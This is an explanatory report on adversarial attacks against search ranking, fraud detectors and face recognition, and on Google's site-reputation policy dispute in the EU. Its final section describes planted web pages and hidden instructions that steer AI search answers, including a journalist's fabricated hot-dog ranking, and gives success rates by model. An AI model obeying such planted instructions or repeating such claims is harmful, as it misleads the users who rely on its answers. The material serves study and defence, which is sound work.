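# Adversarial Attacks on Search Ranking, Fraud Detection and Facial Recognition in Deployed Systems

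## How search ranking, fraud detection and face recognition are attacked

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output that benefits the attacker. The method can be crude or mathematical. For example, an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to report the wrong identity might put on a wig or compute which pixels of a photograph to alter.

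The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces practical examples back to 2004, when researchers showed how to get messages past spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. Researchers published more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

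### What the three systems compute

A search engine's ranker scores each candidate page for a query and orders the results by score. Google engineer Pandu Nayak testified at trial that Google uses signals (measurements of a page) to score tens of thousands of pages and passes the top few hundred to the next stage, Search Engine Land reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a court exhibit from the Google search litigation, reports over 100 raw signals and describes how Google combines them into one final score. Another exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), names the three fundamental signals: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and what users do after clicking on it. These measure relevance to the query. A separate quality score, meant to capture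 trustworthiness, stays largely the same across queries.

Google acknowledges that search engines "do not understand content the way humans do". They use links, words and clicks as stand-ins for quality, and a publisher can obtain all of these without writing a better page. Google's engineers design each signal to push the final score in a consistent direction, so a publisher who can raise one has a reason to keep raising it, at least until doing so triggers a spam filter.

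A fraud classifier scores a payment using details such as the amount, the merchant, the time and the card's recent history. The bank compares the score with a threshold, or often with two. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the bank approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the higher one and sends the rest to an analyst. Because analysts' time is limited, some systems, such as the one in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), instead raise a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Similar classifiers score web pages, for example on the likelihood that a page imitates a bank's login screen.

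A face-recognition system uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers called a template. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Verification compares two templates, as when a passport gate checks a traveler against the passport photograph, and accepts the pair if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Identification compares one template with every template in a database, such as a police watchlist. Each extra face in the database adds another chance of an accidental match, so large searches generally need a stricter threshold. An impostor at the gate needs a similarity above the threshold, while a person trying to evade a watchlist needs to stay below it.

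### What attackers want, control and know

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unusable for others (an availability breakdown), extract private information about its data or design (a privacy compromise), or make it produce the outputs the attacker prefers (an integrity violation). People who want a page ranked, a payment approved or a face accepted are mostly attempting integrity violations.

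Attackers can use evasion or poisoning. Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output for it. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model is trained on so that its later outputs are wrong. Attackers tried this on Gmail's spam filter by sending it millions of emails. The boundary is less clear in systems that update constantly. Google's Navboost signal is a table of how often users clicked each result for each query over the most recent 13 months. False clicks would enter that table and work much like poisoned training data, even though Navboost is not a trained model.

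In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object to pairing the terms "evasion" and "poisoning", because in ordinary security language evasion is the attacker's goal and poisoning is one way to achieve it. The complaint is fair, but the NIST usage is practical because it separates attacks that a defender should look for in the input from those to look for in the training data.

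An attacker's most important capabilities are control over their own inputs, control over some of the training data, and query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and observe the results. These capabilities differ considerably across the three systems. A publisher can rewrite a web page at will and look up its search rank. A fraudster chooses the amount, merchant and timing of a payment but usually learns only whether it went through, and a failed attempt may make the stolen card unusable. An impostor controls what appears in front of the camera, and sometimes the image that reaches the software.

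Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. The attacker knows everything in a white-box attack, little or nothing in a black-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use these labels inconsistently, with one paper's gray box matching another's white box. They recommend stating what the attacker knows about each component.

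Secrecy gives the defender only limited protection. Google argued in court that handing over data about its index, including a spam score for each page, would let spammers reverse engineer some of its algorithms, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. In the exhibit recording his call, Nayak said that a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate certain signals. Google had an interest in making imitation sound easy, since it was resisting orders to share data. Still, anyone can collect queries and results by searching, and an attacker can use them to train a surrogate model, which imitates a target that the attacker cannot inspect.

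### The textbook attack, and why payments and web pages do not fit it

Most research on evasion starts from one small mathematical problem. Let *x* be the list of numbers that describes an input, *f* the model, and *t* the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*, with *d* in *D*,

where *D* is the set of changes the attacker is able to make. The altered input *x* + *d* is an adversarial example.

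To solve the problem, an attacker turns it into a quantity to minimize. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard version, which is the highest score the model gives any unwanted output minus the score it gives *t*. When this difference falls below zero, the model outputs *t*. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would change the difference. The attacker then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the difference, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. For a photograph, *D* keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255 and caps the total change so that a person looking at the picture notices nothing.

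An attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute a gradient directly. An outsider can estimate it by submitting slightly different inputs and observing how the score changes, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can use a surrogate model to compute the change to an input, then try the altered input on the real target. This often works, apparently because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

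This description fits payments and web pages poorly because the numbers in *x* are features that software has calculated from them, and that calculation usually cannot be reversed. Suppose the gradient shows that fewer payments in the past hour would lower a card's fraud score. The fraudster cannot edit that number directly. Waiting would lower it, but would also change the time of day and give the cardholder longer to cancel the card. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. They add that the altered object must still do its job, as a payment must still move money to the fraudster. It must also survive any filtering before it reaches the model and look plausible to a person who inspects it.

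These constraints make computed attacks harder but not impossible. Using a set of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically transplanted code into malicious apps until a leading malware classifier no longer flagged them. This took a few minutes per app on average.

Hiding changes from people matters much less outside the laboratory. Readers of a spam page have no original to compare it with, nobody looks at most card payments, and no guard stands beside an unattended camera. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers don't have to make their changes imperceptible. They may not need gradients either. In the related field of network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using them. This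 is limited evidence that attackers do without gradients, because investigators can seldom tell whether an input was computed or was an educated guess.

### Fooling the model and fooling the system

A deployed model is one part of a larger system, in which other software prepares its input and rules or people decide what to do with its output. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook handles spam in four layers. The first three check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behavior that differs from that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content, and the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are used mostly in that layer. A spammer has to get past every layer, and a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which one was responsible. Facebook may respond by banning the user, removing the post, showing a puzzle that is hard for bots, or waiting.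 Google's guide to its ranking systems also lists separate spam-detection systems, including one named SpamBrain.

An input that fools a model in an experiment may achieve nothing against the system around it. An attack can also succeed without the model making a mistake. In one experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, preprocessing turned one picture into another before it reached an object recognizer, which then correctly labeled the picture it received. Some payment fraud works similarly. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, attributes more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 to manipulation of the payer. In these cases, the real customer uses a real device and password to send money to a criminal, so an identity check can work correctly and still let the fraud through.

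### Counting attacks that look like normal events

Measuring how well a detector works requires the ground truth, which is what each input really was. For a payment, that is whether the cardholder authorized it. For a face, it is who was in front of the camera. For a web page, it depends partly on policy, since the search engine's own rules define what counts as spam.

Comparing the detector's decisions with ground truth gives four outcomes. The table shows them for an imaginary bank that handles one million card payments. Prevalence, the share of all inputs that are attacks, is 0.015%. This is close to the share of card payments (by number) that firms in the European Economic Area reported as fraudulent in 2024. The other two rates are invented. The detection rate, the share of attacks that the detector flags, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that it flags,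 is 0.1%.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud (150)** | 120 caught | 30 missed |
| **Legitimate (999,850)** | about 1,000 false alarms | about 998,850 correctly passed |

Even with a false positive rate this low, roughly eight of every nine alerts are mistakes, because legitimate payments are much more common than fraudulent ones. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 30 missed frauds but would also cause more false alarms.

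The harder problem is that the bank never sees this table. It sees the columns, not the rows. Investigating the alerts will reveal the 120 caught frauds, but the system has recorded the 30 missed ones as normal payments. In the same way, a successful impostor goes into the log as the person being impersonated, and a page that has cheated its way to the top is simply the top result. An operator's count of attacks is therefore a count of those it caught, or in symbols:

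attacks caught = detection rate × attacks made

The operator knows only how many attacks it caught. A count of 120 could mean 150 attacks with 80% caught or 1,500 attacks with 8% caught. If attackers find a better method, the count can fall, which can be mistaken for an improvement. The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, but that number alone doesn't show how many other attempts succeeded.

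Caught attacks are also a biased sample, because they are the ones the existing detector could recognize. Training on them can reinforce the bias. In the card-fraud system with a fixed number of daily alerts, investigators label the payments that raised an alert, and part of the model trains on those labels. A new kind of fraud that raises no alert is missing from that training data.

Fraud victims complain, but not immediately. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. Until then, the bank can only guess which payments are fraudulent. Deng proves that no calculation on the bank's existing records alone can guarantee an error rate below 100% for payments that it has just approved automatically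 and whose outcomes have not yet arrived. Those records would be the same whether all of these payments were legitimate or all were fraudulent.

Deng proposes investigating a random sample of payments regardless of score, and assuming a limit on how fast fraud changes between the audit and the present. Random checks remove the bias, but when attacks are rare, many payments must be investigated to find any. At the imaginary bank, about 30 of every million approved payments are missed frauds, so an audit of 10,000 of them would probably find none.

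## Third-party pages on trusted websites: Google's policy and the European dispute

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so publishers could climb the results by repeating popular words. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wanted a signal that a publisher could not simply type in. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), they treated each link as a recommendation and gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves well recommended. Their measure, PageRank, gives a page *p* the score

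PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × Σ PR(*q*) / *L*(*q*),

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. In other words, each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page receives another 0.15 whether or not anyone links to it. Because the scores depend on one another, a computer starts from a guess and recalculates them all until they stop changing.

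### A link farm in numbers

The free 0.15 made links worth manufacturing. Suppose a publisher creates 100 pages that nobody else links to, and puts a single link on each, leading to the page the publisher wants to promote. Each of the 100 pages scores 0.15. The promoted page scores

0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9,

which is 86 times the score of an unlinked page. Search engineers call this arrangement a link farm.

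The publisher can do better by having the promoted page link back to the 100 pages and to nothing else, so that the score it passes on returns to it. If the promoted page scores *T*, each of the 100 now scores 0.15 + 0.85*T*/100, and

*T* = 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × (0.15 + 0.85*T*/100) = 12.9 + 0.7225*T*.

This gives *T* ≈ 46.5, about 310 times the score of an unlinked page.

A publisher with money can buy links on established pages instead of building a farm. An established page that scores 150 and contains ten links passes 0.85 × 150/10 = 12.75 to each page it links to, as much as all 100 farm pages passed on in the first arrangement. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1999), Page, Brin and colleagues foresaw that people might buy links on important sites and expected the cost to keep this under control, but a market in links developed.

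Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), proposed giving the free allowance only to pages that people had checked. A link farm that could not be reached by links from those pages would then have nothing to pass on. In 2005, Google and other search engines introduced a tag that tells them to ignore a link when ranking. Google still allows publishers to sell links as advertising if they tag them, but treats the sale of untagged links for ranking purposes as spam. In 2012, its Penguin update began demoting sites that had benefited from manipulated links.

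Since 2018, Google has used a machine-learning system called SpamBrain to detect spam. In December 2022, it began using SpamBrain to find sites that buy links and sites that exist to sell them. Google then disregards the links, so they don't help the buyer's site rank. Google reported that SpamBrain caught five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, which could reflect better detection, more spam, or both.

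### Renting a website's reputation

A business can pay a trusted website to host a whole page for it, rather than just a link. Search marketers call this parasite SEO (search engine optimization, the work of making pages rank higher), and Google has called it site reputation abuse. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content and links.

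The method works because Google has to judge pages it knows little about. Its core systems mostly rank individual pages but also use some signals that describe a whole site, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). In its current spam policies, Google adds that it generally presumes a page, including a new one, to match the overall quality of its domain. This is sensible for a newspaper's latest article, which has had no time to attract links or clicks, but it also benefits the payday lender's page. The lender's method is a form of evasion because it chooses where the page appears without altering the ranker, and it relies on a genuine reputation, unlike a link farm, which relies on fake links.

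Google announced a policy against the practice on March 5, 2024. The original definition covered third-party pages that a site published with little or no oversight to manipulate rankings. The policy allowed advertising articles meant for a publication's regular readers, as well as coupon sections that the publisher was actively involved in producing. Google later explained that active involvement meant getting coupons directly from merchants.

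Google began enforcing the policy in May 2024. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that Google relied on human reviewers and described automated detection as future work. A reviewer who finds a violation can impose a manual action, which lowers the affected part of the site in search results or removes it. The site's owner receives a notice and can ask Google to reconsider. Forbes removed its coupon directory that May, and its product-review section, Forbes Advisor, lost significant rankings in September.

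In November 2024, Google tightened the policy so that using third-party content to exploit the host's ranking signals was a violation even if the host supervised the content closely. It had reviewed business arrangements including licensing deals, partial ownership and white-label services, in which a supplier produces content for the host to publish under its own name. Google (2024) concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the third-party nature of the content. Freelance articles and affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission on sales, were not violations in themselves.

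### The European dispute

Google began enforcing the policy in Europe in January 2025. That April, four associations of press publishers asked the European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, to intervene. Their statement, *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google's "Site Reputation Abuse"* (European Publishers Council), describes sharp drops in search rankings for media companies in France, Germany, Poland, Spain, Italy and elsewhere, but gives no figures. It attributes many companies' silence to fear of retaliation.

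The Commission opened an investigation on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. The act requires Google to apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions to businesses that use its search engine, including in how it ranks them (Kirkwood, 2025, *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*). A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

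Google defended the policy as a way to fight "deceptive pay-for-play tactics". It argued that when a payday lender's page appears on a respected site, readers are misled and ranking systems treat the page as the site's own. It said that allowing this would let sites that pay for reputation displace sites that compete with their own content. Google also said that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

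The day after Google's post, the publishers' trade association News Media Europe described the same transaction differently in a near-parody of the post, *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025). In its version, a struggling local newspaper hosts a sponsor's content, including links, to pay for its journalism. The association accepted that the newspaper is trying to "monetise its reputation", but called this a legitimate commercial agreement. The Commission leaned towards the publishers' view when it opened the case. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, it said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money.

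Both sides have a point. The payday-loan example is persuasive because readers are likely to be misled about who produced the page. But that is an argument about disclosure, and a clearly labeled coupon page on a newspaper's site may mislead nobody. The publishers' lost traffic doesn't show that the policy was unfair, since the policy was meant to reduce traffic to pages that ranked well only because of their host.

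A better objection is that Google penalized pages outside its own definition. Kirkwood quotes Richard Reeves, the head of a British trade association for online publishers, who describes a company that ended its contracts with coupon suppliers and moved all the work in-house. Reeves says the company still received a manual penalty and its coupon traffic never recovered. If this account is right, the penalty was a false positive. But Reeves doesn't name the company, and Google says it doesn't take a site's claims about who produced its content at face value.

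Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, alleges that Google launched its own coupon services directly after penalizing rivals. The content strategist Lars Lofgren instead accused the Commission of defending large publishers' revenue from spam while ignoring ranking changes that had wiped out thousands of independent sites, PPC Land reports.

In May 2026, Google offered to change the policy, and the Commission asked interested parties for comments, according to Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google announced the result on August 28. Since August 30, manual actions under the policy have not affected results shown to people searching in the European Economic Area (EEA), the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. They still apply elsewhere.

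In the EEA, Google may instead separate the section from its host. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), a separated section will, over time, rank independently of the rest of the site. Suppose a casino page would rank 30th on its own merits, but the reputation of the newspaper that hosts it lifts it to 5th. A manual action might push the page well below 30th or remove it from the results altogether. Separation should move it gradually back toward 30th, removing the benefit of the newspaper's reputation without penalizing the page further.

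A Commission spokesman welcomed the change as a "repeal" of the policy, and the Commission said it would monitor the new version, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google called the change an adjustment to enforcement, and said it was still concerned that applying the law too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats. Its announcement did not say that the investigation had ended. The Commission had also not issued a formal finding on whether the demotions were lawful, so there was no official ruling on which pages had been manipulative.

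### Counting something nobody has agreed to define

Unlike a fraudulent payment, a manipulative page has no ground truth apart from the definition that the person counting uses.

Google has changed its own definition. The changes affect, for example, a newspaper that runs a coupon section with an outside partner and has its own staff select and edit the offers. In March 2024, the staff's involvement counted in the newspaper's favor, though Google wanted the coupons to come directly from merchants. In November 2024, it stopped mattering if the section's purpose was to exploit the newspaper's ranking signals. Under the policy as revised in August 2026, reviewers ask whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight to make the section fully integrated with the site. Google now gives a section much like this one as an example of a page it is unlikely to act against. The same section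 could therefore move in and out of a count of manipulative pages even if its content stayed the same.

The policy is hard to apply because it depends on motive. Third-party content breaks the rule only if it is on the host site "mainly because of" the host's ranking signals. A sponsor may want both a newspaper's readers and its search position, and the page will not show which mattered more. In principle, the test is whether the sponsor would still have paid if search engines had ignored the newspaper's reputation. Contracts and prices might help to settle this, but researchers rarely see them.

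Reviewers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Google lists four factors they may consider: whether the content's design matches the rest of the site, whether its quality matches, who takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an article promoting a seller of CBD oils. The article has no named author, is not linked from the site's menus, and duplicates the seller's own text. Google would probably act against it outside the EEA. In another example, a freelancer writes original cooking articles with affiliate links for a news site, under their own name and with oversight from the site's editors. Google would probably not act against these articles.

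These distinctions seem reasonable, but a determined publisher could also learn from them what to imitate. Adding an author's name, matching the typography and rewriting the copied text would all make the CBD article look more legitimate, even if the site still hosted it for the ranking. Some of these changes would also improve the page for readers, and it is not obvious when the article would stop being manipulation.

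Counting manual actions reveals little about prevalence even under Google's definition, because Google describes its human reviews under the policy as rare.

### What outside researchers have measured

Researchers outside Google have mostly measured the quality of search results, which they can observe, rather than manipulation. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year on 7,392 product-review queries and compared the results with those of a simple search system run on a large web archive. Most of the product reviews that the search engines returned used affiliate links, compared with only a small share of those in the archive. Pages with more affiliate links also tended to have simpler text. Google's updates had noticeable effects, but most did not last.

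This is good evidence that search engines favored commercial pages more than their share of the web would predict. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, since affiliate links are legitimate and publishers who earn commissions can afford to write more reviews and promote them better. The researchers observed that harmless content and spam were becoming harder to tell apart. They collected their data before Google introduced the site reputation policy, so the study is now useful mainly as a baseline.

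A larger study covers the months when Google introduced the policy. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared as links on social media. They ran each one on Google from a fixed location in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and saved the first page of results each time. They averaged existing quality ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the websites that appeared.

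Google completed three core updates, which are broad changes to ranking, and two spam updates during the study. Average quality rose only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.792. Only about a third of the web addresses that appeared for a query in one round were still there in the next, roughly five months later, but Google had replaced the rest with pages from sites of similar quality.

Google reported a much larger improvement in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). After finishing the March 2024 core update, it said "low-quality, unoriginal content" had fallen by 45%, including the effect of earlier work since 2022. Both findings can be true. If low-quality pages are a small share of all results, removing nearly half of them will hardly change the average. Unoriginal pages can also appear on highly rated sites. Google did not explain in its announcement how it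 identified such content, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

Very low-rated results pages also became modestly less common, which the average does not show. The share of pages with an average rating of 0.5 or less fell by about a quarter, from 0.83% to 0.63%. But this improvement depends on how one defines a bad results page. Robertson and colleagues also counted how often Google warned that results might be unreliable, and trained a model on those warnings to find similar results that Google had not flagged.

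| Share of results pages counted as low quality | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google displayed a low-quality warning | 0.021% | 0.015% | 0% |
| Average site rating of 0.5 or less | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |
| Model at least 90% confident that a warning belonged there | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |

In October 2023, the model flagged more than 50 times as many pages as Google did. Low-rated results declined steadily, while the model's count fell and then rose again. Google's warnings disappeared, but many of the same queries still returned low-quality sites, so the researchers concluded that Google had probably discontinued the warnings.

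The study has a weakness specific to the dispute over third-party pages, which is that it rates whole websites. A payday-loan page on a respected newspaper's site receives the newspaper's rating, so measured quality would rise if that page displaced an honest page on an obscure site. This method relies on the same assumption that parasite SEO exploits, that a page is as good as its host. The queries also came from social media posts written between 2006 and 2023 and were not a representative sample of what people search for. People looking for coupons or loans are more likely to encounter the disputed pages.

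A better study would have people judge individual pages. That seems feasible for quality. Two of the researchers separately judged whether a set of search results deserved a warning, and their agreement was substantial, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it is harder to agree on why a page ranks than on whether it is bad, and a good coupon page could still rank well because of the site that hosts it.

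### Comparing results inside and outside Europe

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that the same page can now rank differently depending on the searcher's location. A researcher could use the European change as something like an experiment by running the same English-language queries from Dublin, inside the EEA, and London, outside it, and comparing the results before and after August 30.

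The researcher would estimate the effect of the change in enforcement by subtracting London's change in ranking from Dublin's, which removes anything that affected both cities equally. Suppose a penalized coupon section ranked 60th in both cities in mid-August, then 20th in Dublin and 55th in London a month later. It rose 40 places in Dublin and 5 in London, so the researcher would attribute 35 places to the change in enforcement.

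A comparison like this could show how much manual actions had lowered pages' rankings and, over a longer period, how much the pages depended on their hosts. Google says that a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so the first weeks should mostly show the effect of lifting the penalty. If the section then fell again in Dublin as Google's systems learned to rank it independently, its earlier position probably depended heavily on the newspaper's reputation. If it stayed at 20th, the newspaper could fairly argue that the section had earned its place. Neither outcome would settle whether using a host's reputation to rank is manipulation, but the second would make the accusation hard to sustain for that page.

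The researcher would first need to know which pages had received manual actions and which ones Google had separated. Google notifies site owners but doesn't publish a list. Some publishers could supply their notices. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026) describes emails that Google sent about two months after the change, telling owners that past actions no longer affected European results. But publishers who feel wronged are probably the most likely to share such emails, which would skew the sample toward the pages that are easiest to defend.

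Other changes to Google's results overlapped with this one. Google released a spam update on August 18 and another in September that finished in October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). These updates were not confined to Europe, so the comparison with London should remove much of their effect, though not all of it if they acted differently on pages that were penalized in one city but not the other. AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries in search results, now appear on more than 80% of searches. They matter most to a study that counts visits, because a page can keep its rank and still lose readers to the summary.

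A separate European case is harder to deal with. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on July 23, the European Commission found that Google favors its own shopping, flight, train and lodging services over competitors' in search results. PPC Land reports that Google had 60 days to fix this, which puts the deadline in late September. Any changes Google made in response could rearrange results in Dublin but not in London within weeks of the change to the spam policy, and subtraction would not remove this effect. A researcher could reduce the problem by avoiding searches for products and travel, but that would leave out many of the queries for which publishers host commercial pages.

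Finally, some of the relevant pages no longer exist. Forbes removed its coupon directory more than two years before the European change, and other publishers may have closed sections or ended contracts after a penalty. Lifting manual actions cannot restore the ranking of deleted pages, so the comparison would cover only the sections that publishers kept online and would miss the policy's effect on publishers that removed theirs.

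## Planted web pages that changed AI search answers

A publisher who pays to put a page on a newspaper's site so that it ranks higher still needs people to click on the search result. With an AI answer, the page's claims can reach people without a click, because a language model reads the page along with several others and writes a reply. Many readers never check where a claim came from.

### How a page gets into an answer

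An AI search system retrieves web pages, then has a language model write an answer from them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, examined ten of these systems and found that at least eight also rewrite the user's question before searching. For example, a system might turn a rambling question about cameras into two or three short queries. It runs these on a search engine or its own index, reorders the results, and gives the best ones to the model, which selects what to use and usually cites its sources.

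A planted page has to get through both stages, so

chance of changing an answer = chance of retrieval × chance that the model adopts the claim once it has the page.

If the system retrieves a page for only one question in 50, the page can change at most 2% of answers, however persuasive it is. Link farms and paid placement on reputable sites raise the chance that a page is retrieved, while text written for the language model is meant to raise the chance that a retrieved page changes the answer. Most experiments measure only one of these chances.

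### The hot dog test

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, ahead of real reporters who had given permission and others he had made up. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews copied his text almost word for word, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

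This is good evidence that the article caused the answers. Germain had credited himself with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place, so the claim could not have come from genuine reporting. Claude's result is harder to interpret because its search may not have returned the article, or the model may have read it and rejected its claim.

The subject made the test easy because Gizmodo found almost no search interest in it. With so few competing pages, a single article could dominate the results, and the model would find nothing to contradict it. Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police by their hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for it, Google's AI Overview described two of the fictional officers. Commercial questions can be nearly as narrow. Gizmodo reports that answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement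 accounts came directly from press releases.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that named her the hot dog champion, but the AI answer still named Germain. He suspected that more pages repeated his claim by then, including the BBC article he wrote to expose it, which would mean that debunking a planted page can help it.

The answers had changed by the time Gizmodo checked. Google's AI Overview said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT produced a list of hypothetical champions and, when pressed for real evidence, dismissed Germain's claim as misleading and linked to his article. Google and OpenAI may have corrected their systems, or the news coverage may have given the models better pages to retrieve, and an outsider can't tell which from the answers alone.

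In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies apply to all of Search, including AI answers. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026) reported on May 15. Google now has clearer grounds to act against an article like Germain's, but the new wording doesn't make such an article easier to recognize.

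### Experiments on search engines in use

Two years earlier, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) had shown in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that a web page could influence an AI answer. They set up 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets. Some pages contained instructions to the language model in text that people could not see. They then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend a camera from their site.

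Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera whose web page contained hidden instructions as a comparable camera whose page did not. When neither page contained instructions, Copilot always recommended both cameras, so the attack worked by making Copilot leave out the competing one. In a test against real cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden instructions raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

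Nestaas and colleagues also let several sellers attack at once. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but all of them lost recommendations as attacks became more common.

The researchers' pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers told the engines to search a particular site. This nearly guarantees retrieval, so the results mostly measure what the engines do with a page after retrieving it. In one test without this restriction, the researchers added an instruction to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well in searches for the laboratory. Copilot and Perplexity, another AI search engine, both repeated the instruction's claim that the page was the most reliable source about the laboratory.

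Chen, Hong and colleagues tested the whole process using real spam. They collected 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a query and a spam page that Google had returned for it. The spam used five older techniques, including link farms and keyword stuffing. They ran each query three times on nine AI search systems, which kept 99.78% of the spam out of their final references. Retrieval blocked most of the spam, stopping 98.2% of the attacks that reached it.

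That figure probably overstates how well the systems recognize spam. ChatGPT did not search at all for about three-quarters of the queries, usually because it treated the query as a statement rather than a request to search. Rewriting a query also changes which pages come back. When the researchers ran the rewritten queries on Google, 98.16% failed to return the original spam page. Many legitimate pages might have disappeared too, so a fair test would also count how many of them still appeared.

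The same team then built 450 test websites promoting invented brands, with 50 sites for each of seven new techniques and two comparison groups. It asked each AI search system ten times for recommendations from those sites. The two most effective techniques were splitting text into shorter paragraphs and filling pages with queries that the system was likely to generate when rewriting a question. On Perplexity, sites with shorter paragraphs made up 28% of the test sites retrieved, compared with 7% for plain sites. An equal split among the nine groups would have given each about 11%.

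These percentages are shares of the successes, so they do not measure how often any one site succeeded. The OpenAI and Google models in the study refused to open the test sites. Shorter paragraphs also may not count as manipulation, since many editors would recommend them for any website.

### Hidden instructions and false agreement

Hidden instructions seem to have become much less effective. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real Google results for each question, replaced either the first result or the first three with planted pages, and checked whether the model recommended the attacker's product. They also ran every question with the original results as a control.

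| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden factual claims | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A misleading search summary of a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
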